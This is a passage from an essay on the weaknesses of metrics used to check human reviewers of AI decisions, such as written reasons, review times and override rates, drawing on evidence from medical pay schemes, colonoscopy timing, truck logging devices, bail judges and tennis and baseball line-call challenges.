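| Foot screening for people with diabetes | Tick box | −22.8 points |
| Blood pressure at or below 150/90 in people with hypertension | Staff enter a reading | −13.7 points |
| Blood sugar at or below the loosest of three targets in diabetes | Laboratory result, automatic | −5.0 points |
| Blood-thinning treatment for heart disease | Mostly electronic prescriptions | −1.4 points (not statistically significant) |

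Morales and colleagues conclude that ending payment probably had small negative effects on actual care and a larger effect on documentation. The pattern mostly fits that conclusion, but doctors may have stopped doing some care plans and foot examinations, which take time, and the fall in English thyroid tests shows that some care did change. The earlier ticks may still have been accurate, since a doctor who still advises patients to exercise has little reason to tick the box once nobody pays for it. An employer that stops requiring written reasons should likewise expect its files to deteriorate faster than its reviewers' scrutiny does.

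Blood pressure records can mislead even when the measurements are real. Ho and colleagues describe evidence that the readings which counted towards payment were systematically lower than those from other times of year, and sat at the payment target. Doctors can measure again when the first reading is too high, and Morales and colleagues note that practices could enter one reading in the field that counted and leave another in free text. Treatment also accounted for some of the low readings. When the NHS temporarily tightened the target for younger patients, doctors repeated more measurements, particularly after a first reading that missed it, but they also prescribed slightly more medication.

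Automating a measurement removes some of the freedom staff have in recording it. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* describes eleven American clinics that switched from manual to automated blood pressure monitors in 2012. Under manual measurement, 32.8% of readings ended in zero, when 20% would have been normal for staff trained to read to an even number. With the machines, 12.4% did, against an expected 10%. The machines prevented rounding, but staff could still decide when to stop measuring. Readings of 138, just under the common threshold of 140, remained more frequent than expected, especially as the last reading of a visit.

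Doctors could also change who counted. The scheme paid according to

achievement = N / (P − E),

where P is the number of patients with the condition, E the number whom the practice excluded as unsuitable, and N the number who met the target. Exclusions protect patients whom the target would harm, such as someone with terminal cancer. But take a practice with 100 heart patients, 60 of whom have their blood pressure under control. Its achievement is 60%. In the scheme's early years payment for this item rose in a straight line between 25% and 70%, so the practice would earn 78% of the available points. If it excluded 15 of the other 40 patients, its achievement would become 60/85, or 70.6%, and it would earn all of them without treating anyone.

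Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008), in *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract*, tested for this in 916 Scottish practices. Excluding more patients benefited practices below the upper threshold but not those already above it. They compared the two groups' exclusions in the following year, when the price of a point had risen by 75%, and found that practices that had been below the threshold excluded more patients. Possibly inappropriate exclusions were 0.87% of patients in those practices according to the paper's abstract, but figures in its introduction imply 1.3%. These made up between a ninth and a seventh of all exclusions, so most exclusions were probably legitimate.

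Most practices also treated more patients than the payments required. Gravelle and colleagues calculate that they could have treated 11.8% fewer without losing income, and read this as a sign of altruism. According to *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, doctors were slightly more likely to exclude patients who were older or poorer or had several illnesses, and these patients were more likely to die in the following year. This pattern doesn't show whether the exclusions were justified or made to raise scores, because exclusion is most often justified for these patients, and they are also the most likely to lower a practice's score.

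If a company scores its AI reviewers on the share of eligible decisions that carry a full explanation, a reviewer can exclude awkward cases from the score by marking them as duplicates or as referred elsewhere. The company would need to sample those cases too.

Evidence from outside the practices' own records is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which emergency admissions for the conditions covered by the scheme fell by about 8% relative to other admissions by the third year, although other policies changed at the same time. Another study found that deaths from those conditions did not fall faster than in comparable countries. The scheme may have improved some care, but by much less than the records indicated. The comparison with AI oversight is strongest for the existence of this gap between recorded and actual improvement. It is weaker for the size of the gap, because the practices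 had a quarter of their income at stake, while few reviewers are paid by the completed form.

### Reasons written by AI

Chatbots can make written reasons much weaker evidence of scrutiny. Suppose reviewers check 70 out of 100 cases carefully and skim the other 30. If 95% of the careful reviews and 30% of the skimmed ones include a specific, plausible reason, a manager who sees such a reason can be 88% confident that the review was careful. If every reviewer then gets a chatbot that can read the file, and 95% of the skimmed reviews include a good reason too, that confidence drops to 70%, the same as before the manager read anything, even though more files contain good reasons.

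People paid to read and judge do use language models this way. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and the text itself that 33–46% of online workers asked to summarise medical abstracts had used one. Scientific peer reviewers are a closer parallel, since their written reasons are almost the only sign that they read the paper. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially altered 6.5–16.9% of the text of reviews at several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers less likely to respond to rebuttals. In November 2025, the detection company Pangram Labs estimated that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

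None of these people were overseeing an AI system under a monitoring scheme, and the figures depend on detection methods that make mistakes. AI-written prose also doesn't prove that nobody read the paper. A reviewer may read it carefully and then ask a chatbot to turn her notes into fluent English. There is a small parallel among the emergency doctors, who at one hospital had scribes helping with nearly all their notes. Observers confirmed 36.7% of symptom groups in notes with a scribe and 40.1% in those without. For examinations, the figures were 53.6% and 52.8%. The study was too small to detect modest differences, but its figures don't suggest that who typed the note mattered much.

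For this reason, a ban on chatbots, or software that tries to detect them, would catch a careful reviewer who wanted help with her English but miss a careless one who typed "agree with ranking" herself. Colorado requires that a review requested by a rejected candidate take place without AI assistance, but compliance will be hard to verify from the written file.

The danger is greater when the chatbot and the system under review rely on the same material. If a ranking tool misreads an applicant's employment dates and the recruiter asks a chatbot to justify the ranking from the tool's summary, the chatbot will probably write a sensible paragraph about the applicant's short work history. The file then appears to contain two independent judgements that agree, but both rest on the same misread dates. Even a form that asks for the dates no longer guarantees that the recruiter looks them up. A chatbot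 with access to the CV can fill in the form, perhaps correctly, and the recruiter could still approve the ranking without noticing that the dates contradict it.

Written reasons still have some other uses. A rejected applicant can contest a false statement about her work history whoever wrote it, and the recruiter who signed it remains responsible. But a manager who wants to know whether the recruiter examined the case needs another way to find out. One quick option is to pick a few of the day's decisions and ask the recruiter to explain them in person, without the file. Even a recruiter who read a case carefully may have forgotten details such as dates, so the manager should ask what she compared and what would have changed her mind, which she is more likely to remember.

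## Review time: when a longer look finds more and when it does not

Review time is harder to fake than a written reason, but it may still be poor evidence of scrutiny. Colonoscopy provides a way to test this because hospitals record both how long doctors look and what they find.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back out while inspecting the bowel wall. *Withdrawal time* is how long the second part takes. The doctor is looking mainly for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. A laboratory examines the removed tissue, so doctors can't raise the rate by removing harmless growths. If the patients are similar, a higher rate should mean fewer missed adenomas, but the rate doesn't measure the share of adenomas found, because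 nobody knows how many the doctor missed.

### Where the minimum time came from

*Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (Barclay, Vicari and colleagues, 2006) covers 2,053 screening examinations by 12 experienced doctors in one community practice. When the doctors removed nothing, their withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Experts already considered six minutes the minimum for an adequate inspection, so the researchers divided the doctors at that point. Those who averaged six minutes or more found precancerous or cancerous growths in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors.

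According to Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, studies like this led professional societies to put a six-minute minimum in their guidelines, and American societies raised it to eight minutes in 2024. Barclay and colleagues, however, had called their own study preliminary. It compared different doctors, and the slower ones may also have been more thorough in other ways, so it could not show that a fast doctor would find more by slowing down.

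### What happened when doctors slowed down

Later studies changed how long doctors took. Sawhney, Cury and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time*, followed a hospital that asked all 42 of its colonoscopy doctors to spend at least seven minutes withdrawing the scope. Nurses recorded the times, and the hospital told the doctors how often they had complied.

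Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate*, had nurses at a Swiss university hospital secretly time seven doctors for four and a half months. The researchers then told the doctors about the timing and kept timing them for another four and a half months.

For *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008), Barclay, Vicari and Greenlaw returned to their own practice and combined an eight-minute minimum withdrawal time with specific inspection techniques. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, describes the target as two minutes for each segment of the bowel.

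*Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020) has the strongest design. The trial randomly assigned 1,027 patients to a six-minute or nine-minute withdrawal, and doctors used a timer to adjust their speed.

| What changed for the doctors | Time | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-minute rule with compliance reports | Examinations meeting the rule rose from 65% to almost 100% | No increase from 0.48 polyps per examination |
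| Open timing after secret timing | Median rose from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes when doctors removed nothing | Patients with an adenoma rose from 21.4% to 36.0% |
| Eight-minute minimum with inspection techniques | Some doctors averaged at least eight minutes, others less | Patients with a precancerous or cancerous growth rose from 23.5% to 34.7% |
| Nine minutes instead of six, by random assignment | Three minutes longer by design | Patients with an adenoma were 36.6% instead of 27.1% |

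The trial is good evidence that extra time can itself help, since patients were randomly assigned to the longer examination. The difference of 9.5 percentage points means one more patient with a detected adenoma for every 10 or 11 examined. At three extra minutes per examination, each additional patient with a detected adenoma takes about half an hour of extra inspection. But Sawhney and colleagues found no increase in detection of polyps of any size, despite almost full compliance with a longer minimum inspection time.

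Part of the explanation may be that doctors at Sawhney's hospital had less room to improve. In the Swiss study, 85% of the examinations without an intervention took less than six minutes when timed secretly, compared with 13% when timed openly. The share that met the six-minute minimum therefore rose by about 72 percentage points, and detection rose by 14.6 points. At Sawhney's hospital, the share meeting the minimum could have risen by only about 35 points. If detection had risen in the same proportion as in Switzerland, it would have gained about 7 points. The comparison is crude because the minimums differed and Sawhney and colleagues counted polyps per examination instead of patients with adenomas. Still, a gain near that size should have been visible in 23,910 examinations.

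Two other hospitals started timing doctors who may already have been slow. *Effect of quality metric monitoring and colonoscopy performance* (2016) describes six doctors at a veterans' hospital in Pittsburgh who learned that nurses would time them but received no target. They averaged 9.7 minutes, and their detection rate was 42.6%, down from 46.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Effect of simply recording colonoscopy withdrawal time on polyp and adenoma detection* (2010), doctors averaged 11 minutes on screening examinations that found nothing. They found polyps in 41.2% of examinations, up from 37.7%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Neither hospital had measured times beforehand, so we don't know whether the doctors slowed down.

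Khader and colleagues found a similar levelling off in 31,780 examinations from 2025. They grouped the examinations by how long the doctor usually took when there was nothing to find. Doctors in the fastest group averaged 3.6 minutes and found adenomas in 14.2% of patients. The rate was 20.9% in the group averaging 5.6 minutes, 23.0% at 6.9 minutes and 22.1% at 8.6 minutes.

This can be reconciled with the trial, where going from six minutes to nine helped. Khader and colleagues compared doctors who had chosen their own speeds, and a skilled doctor may need less time than an unskilled one. The trial changed the speed for otherwise similar patients. Its less experienced doctors gained the most. Their detection rate was 36.8% at nine minutes and 23.5% at six.

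It also matters how doctors use the extra minutes. Sawhney's doctors had a target time, and the nurse recorded their exact time when they had finished. A doctor who is nearly done after five minutes can comply by lingering over the last stretch of bowel. Doctors in the trial used the timer to pace the whole withdrawal, and their gains were largest in the proximal colon, where withdrawal starts. Detection there was 21.4% at nine minutes and 11.9% at six. Nobody recorded whether Sawhney's doctors lingered at the end, but lingering would explain the result well.

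The 2008 Illinois protocol also included instructions on how to use the time, so its effect could have come from the technique, the extra time or both. Doctors who averaged at least eight minutes found growths in 37.8% of patients, compared with 23.3% for those who averaged less, which was almost exactly the whole group's rate before the protocol. Perhaps the techniques need the extra time to work, or perhaps the doctors who didn't take the extra time didn't use the techniques either.

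The Swiss result is the most encouraging for monitoring, because detection rose sharply after doctors were told they were being timed. The share of men among the patients fell from 55% to 46%, which should have lowered detection a little, since men have more adenomas. However, the study had only seven doctors, and the phase in which they knew about the timing always came second. Vavricka and colleagues did not assess technique, so the doctors may have inspected more carefully as well as more slowly, and the study was too short to show whether the improvement lasted. NEJM Journal Watch commented that monitoring withdrawal time had shown limited impact when hospitals used no other quality measure, presumably because technique has to improve too.

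### Why the correlation weakens

Suppose three caseworkers spend 40, 80 and 120 seconds reading each AI decision on a benefit claim. On the 60-second curve from the earlier example, they catch 49%, 74% and 86% of errors. Their employer notices that slower caseworkers catch more and requires everyone to spend 120 seconds.

If the two faster caseworkers leave each claim open and wait, all three log 120 seconds, but their catch rates are still 49%, 74% and 86%. Review time, which had predicted the catch rate perfectly, no longer predicts it at all. If the faster two spend the extra time reading instead, all three catch 86%, but the employer sees the same log.

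In real colonoscopies, doctors who work at similar speeds can differ widely in how much they find. Among the 44 doctors in Khader and colleagues' study who averaged six to eight minutes, detection rates ranged from 10.2% to 41.3%. Differences between their patients will account for some of that range, but time explained only about 19% of the variation between doctors overall.

The correlation can also weaken without anyone wasting time. A thorough doctor's withdrawal time is longer partly because the doctor washes away residue and looks behind the folds of the bowel. Another doctor who slows down to follow a rule does not gain these habits by doing so, and may spend the extra minutes looking again at the parts that were easy to see.

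Rewarding detection instead of time creates its own problems. In the last phase of the Pittsburgh study, the hospital offered a bonus to doctors with a detection rate above 25%. Three of the six doctors then rated noticeably fewer patients' bowels as adequately clean, although the preparation had not changed. A poor rating gives a doctor an excuse for finding little, and it can lead to unnecessary repeat examinations. But the bonus may not have been the cause, because even the lowest of the six doctors' detection rates over the whole study, 31.4%, was above the threshold.

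### Errors in the clock

All this relies on recorded times, which are often wrong. *Assisted documentation as a new focus for artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2023) compared reported withdrawal times with video and found that they differed by more than 20% in 33 of 50 examinations without an intervention. Hospitals have no standard way to measure withdrawal time, and doctors disagree about when it starts.

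The errors can also favour the doctor. *A prospective study evaluating an artificial intelligence-based system for withdrawal time measurement* (Kafetzis, Sodmann and colleagues, 2025) checked the times that doctors reported in 126 routine examinations. Doctors overstated the time in 88% of the 25 examinations that took less than six minutes after subtracting interventions. These may have been honest mistakes, because the doctors were mostly estimating and it is easy to forget to subtract the minutes spent removing a polyp. By contrast, the Swiss doctors estimated their times accurately when they knew that a nurse was timing them with a stopwatch.

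Automatic clocks are prone to different errors. The software in Khader and colleagues' study started timing withdrawal when it detected the far end of the bowel. In about 7% of examinations it did not confirm that landmark, and in most of those it logged almost the whole procedure as withdrawal, roughly doubling the recorded time. Review software could similarly overstate review time if it starts the clock when a reviewer opens a batch rather than when she reaches the item she is deciding on.

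### Truck drivers with a tamper-resistant clock

A more reliable clock would fix those errors, but people can still change how they use the time. American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window, and most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile, according to the trade publication FreightWaves. Many used to record their hours on paper, which they could falsify. From 18 December 2017, the government required nearly all of them to use electronic logging devices, which are much harder to manipulate.

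Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, used crash counts and millions of roadside inspections to see what changed. Their control group was eight large companies that had installed the devices years earlier. If the mandate affected driving, small companies should have changed relative to these eight.

After monitoring devices became mandatory in trucks, companies with a single truck had 43% fewer recorded violations of the working-hours rules, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. The actual improvement may have been larger, because a well-falsified paper log would not have counted as a violation before the mandate. But the same companies had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely.

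The researchers call this *offence displacement*, meaning that people break monitored rules less often and other rules more often. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles an hour would have an incentive to drive faster, because covering the same distance in the legal 11 hours requires an average of about 65.

The government had expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Scott and colleagues found that crashes at small companies did not fall relative to those at large ones and may have risen. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, their account in MHL News of their earlier analysis, reports that weekly crashes among independent owner-operators rose 11.6% between comparable periods of 2017 and 2018, while large companies saw a slight, statistically insignificant fall.

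The evidence on speeding is less settled. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* quotes Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, who found a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry when he compared the eight months before strict enforcement began in April 2018 with the eight months after. More than three of his "before" months fell after the mandate had started, and his totals included the large companies, so both findings could be right. Violation counts also depend on how often the police stop trucks.

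The drivers faced a maximum time and the colonoscopy doctors a minimum, but both could meet the limit while changing something that was not timed. An AI reviewer who must clear 200 items a day and spend at least 90 seconds on each high-risk one can make up the time by rushing the rest. Her employer would have to measure how carefully she reviews the other items to know whether the rule improved her reviewing overall. The comparison is weakest on motive, since few reviewers lose income for every minute they spend.

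### What a minimum review time can establish

A very short review time can rule out scrutiny. Suppose an AI system drafts a 1,000-word letter refusing a benefit claim, and the reviewer approves it after six seconds. Reading it would take her four minutes at 250 words a minute, and one minute even at four times that speed, so she can't have read it in the recorded time. Her manager should still check whether she read it earlier or in another program, and whether the clock worked. Khader and colleagues considered an average below three minutes too short for a complete examination, but suspected that such averages mostly came from shorter procedures, unfinished ones or timing errors.

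For this test, the minimum should be the shortest time in which a careful reviewer could check that kind of item. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of AI-assisted colonoscopy, notes that strong doctors can detect many adenomas in a short time, while weak ones need 11 to 14 minutes. An employer that sets the minimum at the average time will flag some of its best reviewers and encourage them to wait before clicking.

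A long review time doesn't prove that the reviewer looked carefully, because they may have spent it answering email. Even in colonoscopy, withdrawal time includes moments when the picture is too dark or blurred to inspect, as *Development of a convolutional neural network-based AI-assisted multi-task colonoscopy withdrawal quality control* points out. Review time is probably weaker evidence in an office, where a reviewer can do something else more easily than a doctor holding the camera can.

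Review time becomes even weaker evidence of careful review once reviewers know the minimum. Drivers who supervise automated steering learn how long they can wait between reminders, and a reviewer can learn a 90-second rule within a day. Small increases in review time are also hard to interpret. In an experiment by Almog, observed workers spent an extra two seconds, which could have been a useful second look or just hesitation before clicking.

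Adding up the review times for a whole shift can reveal problems that are not visible in individual times. A reviewer who decides on 400 AI outputs in eight hours has an average of at most 72 seconds for each. If her log shows two minutes on every one, the total is more than 13 hours, so she must have had more than one open at once. An employer can do the same sum before setting a minimum review time. If it assigns 400 outputs per eight-hour shift and requires two minutes of undivided attention for each, no reviewer can comply honestly.

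## Override rates: reviewers adjust how often they disagree

Reviewers can log long review times while doing something else, so a manager might prefer to judge them by their decisions, using the override rate. But a low rate can mean either that the AI is accurate or that the reviewer is inattentive. A rate that seems reasonable doesn't prove that the reviewer is judging well either, because some overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one.

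Let q be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the reviewer's catch rate, and f the share of correct outputs that she overrides by mistake. Then

override rate = q·c + (1 − q)·f.

If a tool gets 10% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides 10% of its outputs, but so does a reviewer who rejects every tenth output without looking. The perfect reviewer's final decisions are all correct, while the other's are correct 82% of the time on average, which is worse than the tool's 90% accuracy without review.

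In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule a risk algorithm. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. The paper offers suggestive evidence that these better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to highly salient events. Pushing all the judges to override more would probably have improved decisions in only a few courtrooms.

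A reviewer's override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, how well she can spot its errors, and how sure she has to be before she disagrees (her *threshold*). Getting better at spotting errors takes time and effort, but she can change her threshold as soon as she hears that someone is counting her overrides.

### Freelancers whose agreement with an AI was visible

The most direct evidence comes from a July 2025 field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025). Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After choosing a category, each worker saw the answer of an AI that Almog had truthfully described as 85% accurate. If the two answers differed, workers could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's.

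The job paid $10 for about half an hour. Almog told the workers that the firm would invite 30% of them back at double the pay, guided by feedback from a human resources specialist. Almog then randomly varied what the specialist would see and told the workers. In the private group, the specialist saw only the share of final answers that were right. In two other groups, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. Workers in one of these two groups learned that the specialist had received assurances about every candidate's track record.

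All the workers knew that the specialist was told to judge only who would be most accurate if they did the same AI-assisted task again. Anyone who wanted the second job therefore had good reason to follow the AI whenever it was more likely to be right. One worker later withdrew, leaving 449. The two groups with visible switching behaved almost identically, so the table combines them.

| | Switching private | Switching visible |
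|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% (could be chance) |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Time spent on the first answer | 21.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds (weak evidence of a difference) |

These figures imply that the workers rejected about 21% of the AI's answers when the specialist could see their switching, compared with about 17% when it was private. Accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, although the higher rejection rate would look like more independent oversight on a dashboard. The share of workers who were more accurate than the AI, which scored 85%, fell from 24.7% to 18.5%.

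The workers do not seem to have made up for using the AI less, either by looking harder at the images or by choosing more carefully when to follow it. They took about two seconds longer over their first answers, but those answers were not measurably better. To test whether they had become choosier, Almog took the private group's results and cancelled 14% of their switches at random. This cut the average gain from the AI's help from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the other workers gained, so those workers' additional disagreements were worth about as much as random ones.

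Almog attributes the change to *image concerns*, or worry about how one looks to others. After the task, workers chose which of three traits their public feedback should emphasise. Among those who expected the feedback to reveal whether they had used the AI more than average, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% in the private group. Reassuring workers about what the specialist thought of them made no difference. Many said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

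Their worry was reasonable, at least if evaluators think as the workers did. Almog invited some workers back and asked 93 of them to score 20 colleagues from 0 to 100. Their bonus depended partly on how accurate one of those colleagues had been in the second job, and colleagues with higher scores were more likely to be chosen. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a colleague's score by one point, while an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Three extra switches lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Some of that penalty may have been sensible, since accuracy over 50 images is partly luck and someone who needed less help may have been more skilled.

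In Almog's model, a worker switches when

p ≤ κ − λ,

where p is the worker's confidence in the first answer, κ is the chance that the AI is right, and λ is the penalty for one more switch, measured in correct answers. With no penalty, the worker should keep only answers that are more than 85% likely to be right. A worker who expected a penalty of 0.36 would keep any answer that was more than 49% likely to be right, and so would reject a good deal of useful advice.

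None of Almog's workers was as accurate alone as the AI, so disagreeing more was likely to make them less accurate. Disagreeing more can help when the AI is less accurate than the reviewer. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, where the AI was wrong about every recording, the physicians would have benefited from overriding it more often for any reason. Almog's workers also did one short job for an employer they barely knew, and reviewers who have worked with the same manager for years may worry less about how one number looks. But of the evidence in this area, the experiment most closely resembles tracking override rates on a dashboard, because the workers decided whether to accept an AI's answers and knew that someone would see how often they did.

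### Tennis officials and the more awkward reversal

In professional tennis, officials make the first decision and a machine checks it. This reverses the roles in AI oversight, so tennis cannot show how well people oversee an AI. It does show how people adjust their decision thresholds when a check can expose two kinds of mistake and one is more unpleasant to correct.

From 2006, tennis players at many tournaments could challenge a line call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, then showed on a big screen where the ball had landed, and its result replaced the official's call. If Hawk-Eye showed that a ball called in was out, the challenger usually won the point. If a ball called out was in, the call had already stopped a rally that should have continued. The chair umpire then had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players could dispute that decision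 too.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares officials' first calls in 109 men's tennis matches where players could not challenge calls with those in 589 matches where they could. The comparison was possible because Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before they allowed challenges.

Once players could challenge calls, officials became more likely to call close balls "in". For balls landing up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. For balls landing up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell 4.1 points. The first change is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the second could easily be chance by itself (p = 0.256).

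Comparing the two sides of the line gives stronger evidence. The change just outside the line was 14.5 points larger than the average change in the first 40 mm inside it (p = 0.034). In a sample limited to events observed both with and without challenges, the difference was 10.2 points and no longer statistically significant, but that sample had half as many tournaments.

Overall, the officials' error rate within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a difference that could be due to chance. Hoak (2024), in *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?*, reported an 8% drop in mistakes based on an earlier version of the research. The November 2026 estimate is about the same size, but Almog and colleagues no longer treat it as a clear improvement. On serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the officials' error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

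The officials seem to have cared more about how awkward a reversal would be than how likely it was. Hawk-Eye challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls and only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls, so officials who wanted as few corrections as possible should have leaned towards calling balls out, but they leaned towards calling them in.

Officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, they shifted their later close calls away from that kind of mistake, and the shift was 8.9 points larger for each reversed "out" call than for each reversed "in" call. Almog and colleagues cannot rule out other causes, such as officials learning from the replays, although a leading official told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

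Whether this change was for the better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Before any corrections, mistaken "in" calls rose from 5.6 to 6.2 per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line, while mistaken "out" calls fell from 8.3 to 6.3. Almog and colleagues calculate that, if correcting a mistake has no downside, the tennis officials' response made the review system less valuable only if an uncorrected "in" mistake is more than about four times as bad as an uncorrected "out" mistake. A benefits office could face such a ratio if wrongly stopping someone's income does far more harm than wrongly paying a claim. It would need to count the two mistakes separately, because a fall in the total could hide a rise in the more harmful one.

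### Baseball umpires who moved the edge of the strike zone

Major League Baseball introduced its own challenge system in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it did not. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and a camera system then upholds or reverses it. According to TSN's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut season* (2026), the cameras reversed 54% of challenged calls. Players choose which calls to challenge, so this figure is not the umpires' overall error rate.

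*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026 to estimate where umpires placed the edge of the zone and how sharply their calls changed from ball to strike there. Umpires who get better at seeing where pitches go change their calls more sharply at the edge and make fewer mistakes on both sides of it, while those who only move the edge inwards call fewer incorrect strikes but more incorrect balls.

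In 2026 the edge moved further towards the automated zone than the trend of the previous eleven seasons predicted, while its sharpness stayed on trend. Changeups, a slower type of pitch, show the trade-off most clearly. Near the edge, umpires called 20.2% of changeups outside the zone strikes, down from an average of 40.8% in earlier seasons, but they also called 18.1% of those inside the zone balls, up from 13.3%. For four-seam fastballs, the first rate fell from 41.9% to 25.0% and the second hardly changed, probably because the long-run improvement in sharpness offset the increase in wrongly called balls from moving the edge.

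The main weakness of this evidence is that the league changed its definition of the strike zone in the same season. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the 2026 zone and adjusted their estimates of the edge for the change, but they cannot fully separate the umpires' response to challenges from their response to the new definition. Some calls counted as mistakes in earlier seasons may have been correct under the old definition.

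Individual corrections had a short-lived effect. After the cameras changed a ball to a strike, the umpire's strike zone expanded at that edge for the rest of the game, compared with games in which the cameras had upheld a similar call. After they changed a strike to a ball, the zone seemed to contract, though that result could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues could not detect either change at the start of the umpire's next game, although smaller effects may have lasted. If reviewers of AI respond similarly, showing them a few of their mistakes may change their decisions that day without making them better at spotting errors.

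The pressure from challenges can also be uneven. Each failed challenge leaves a team with one fewer, so one side can run out before the other. Almog and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, *Avoiding Being Caught* by Michopoulos and colleagues, as evidence that this imbalance can shift umpires' thresholds within a game.

People who check AI decisions on benefits could also face uneven pressure. Claimants may appeal when they lose a benefit, but they have little reason to appeal when they receive too much. If the office learns about mistakes mainly from appeals, a caseworker can improve her record by overriding more of the AI's refusals and leaving its approvals alone, without reading either more carefully. Her overall override rate would rise, and the office could not tell from it that she had stopped looking for overpayments.

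### Judges who agreed more under scrutiny

Scrutiny can also make people disagree with an algorithm less often. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct (violations by defendants awaiting trial) changed little throughout.

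A plausible reason is that voters hear about defendants who commit crimes after a judge releases them, especially if an algorithm had advised against release, but rarely about defendants who were detained unnecessarily. Almog points out that an election changes judges' incentives as well as how closely the public watches them, so this evidence cannot show how much of the effect came from concern about image.

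Following a recommendation may also protect judges from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some bail cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. According to Almog and colleagues, judges had the same information about the defendant's risk either way, which is consistent with the recommendation shielding them from blame. Albright did not study monitoring, but the finding helps explain why a reviewer might think it safer to make a mistake by agreeing with the AI than by overriding it.

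The freelancers and the judges moved in opposite directions because different choices made them look bad. The freelancers thought that agreeing with the AI too often would suggest they lacked confidence, while a judge could suffer badly from a single disagreement in the wrong case. So an employer can't predict whether monitoring will make its reviewers disagree with the AI more or less often until it knows which disagreements will count against them, and whether agreement can too. Accountability doesn't always distort judgment, and it can reduce bias under some conditions, as Lee and colleagues note, citing earlier work by Lerner and Tetlock.

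### The cost of unequal paperwork

An employer can discourage disagreement with an AI without threatening anyone. For example, its software might let a caseworker accept the AI's decision with one click but require a written reason to reject it. The requirement seems sensible, since somebody may later have to defend the override, but it also makes agreeing less work than disagreeing.

Suppose a reason takes her three minutes to write, and she would give up ten minutes of her time to make a wrong decision right. If she thinks there is a probability p that the AI's decision is wrong, overriding it is worth the trouble when

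10p − 10(1 − p) > 3,

or when p is above 65%. The threshold depends on which decisions need a reason.

| Decisions that need a written reason | She overrides if she thinks the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|
| All or none | 50% |
| Overrides only | 65% |
| Acceptances only | 35% |

If a reviewer is so busy that she values a correct decision at only three minutes of her time, she never gains by overriding under the "overrides only" rule, even when she is certain that the AI is wrong. The rule for acceptances instead gives her a reason to reject decisions that are probably right. These rules change how readily she overrides, but she may be no better or worse at telling good decisions from bad ones under any of them.

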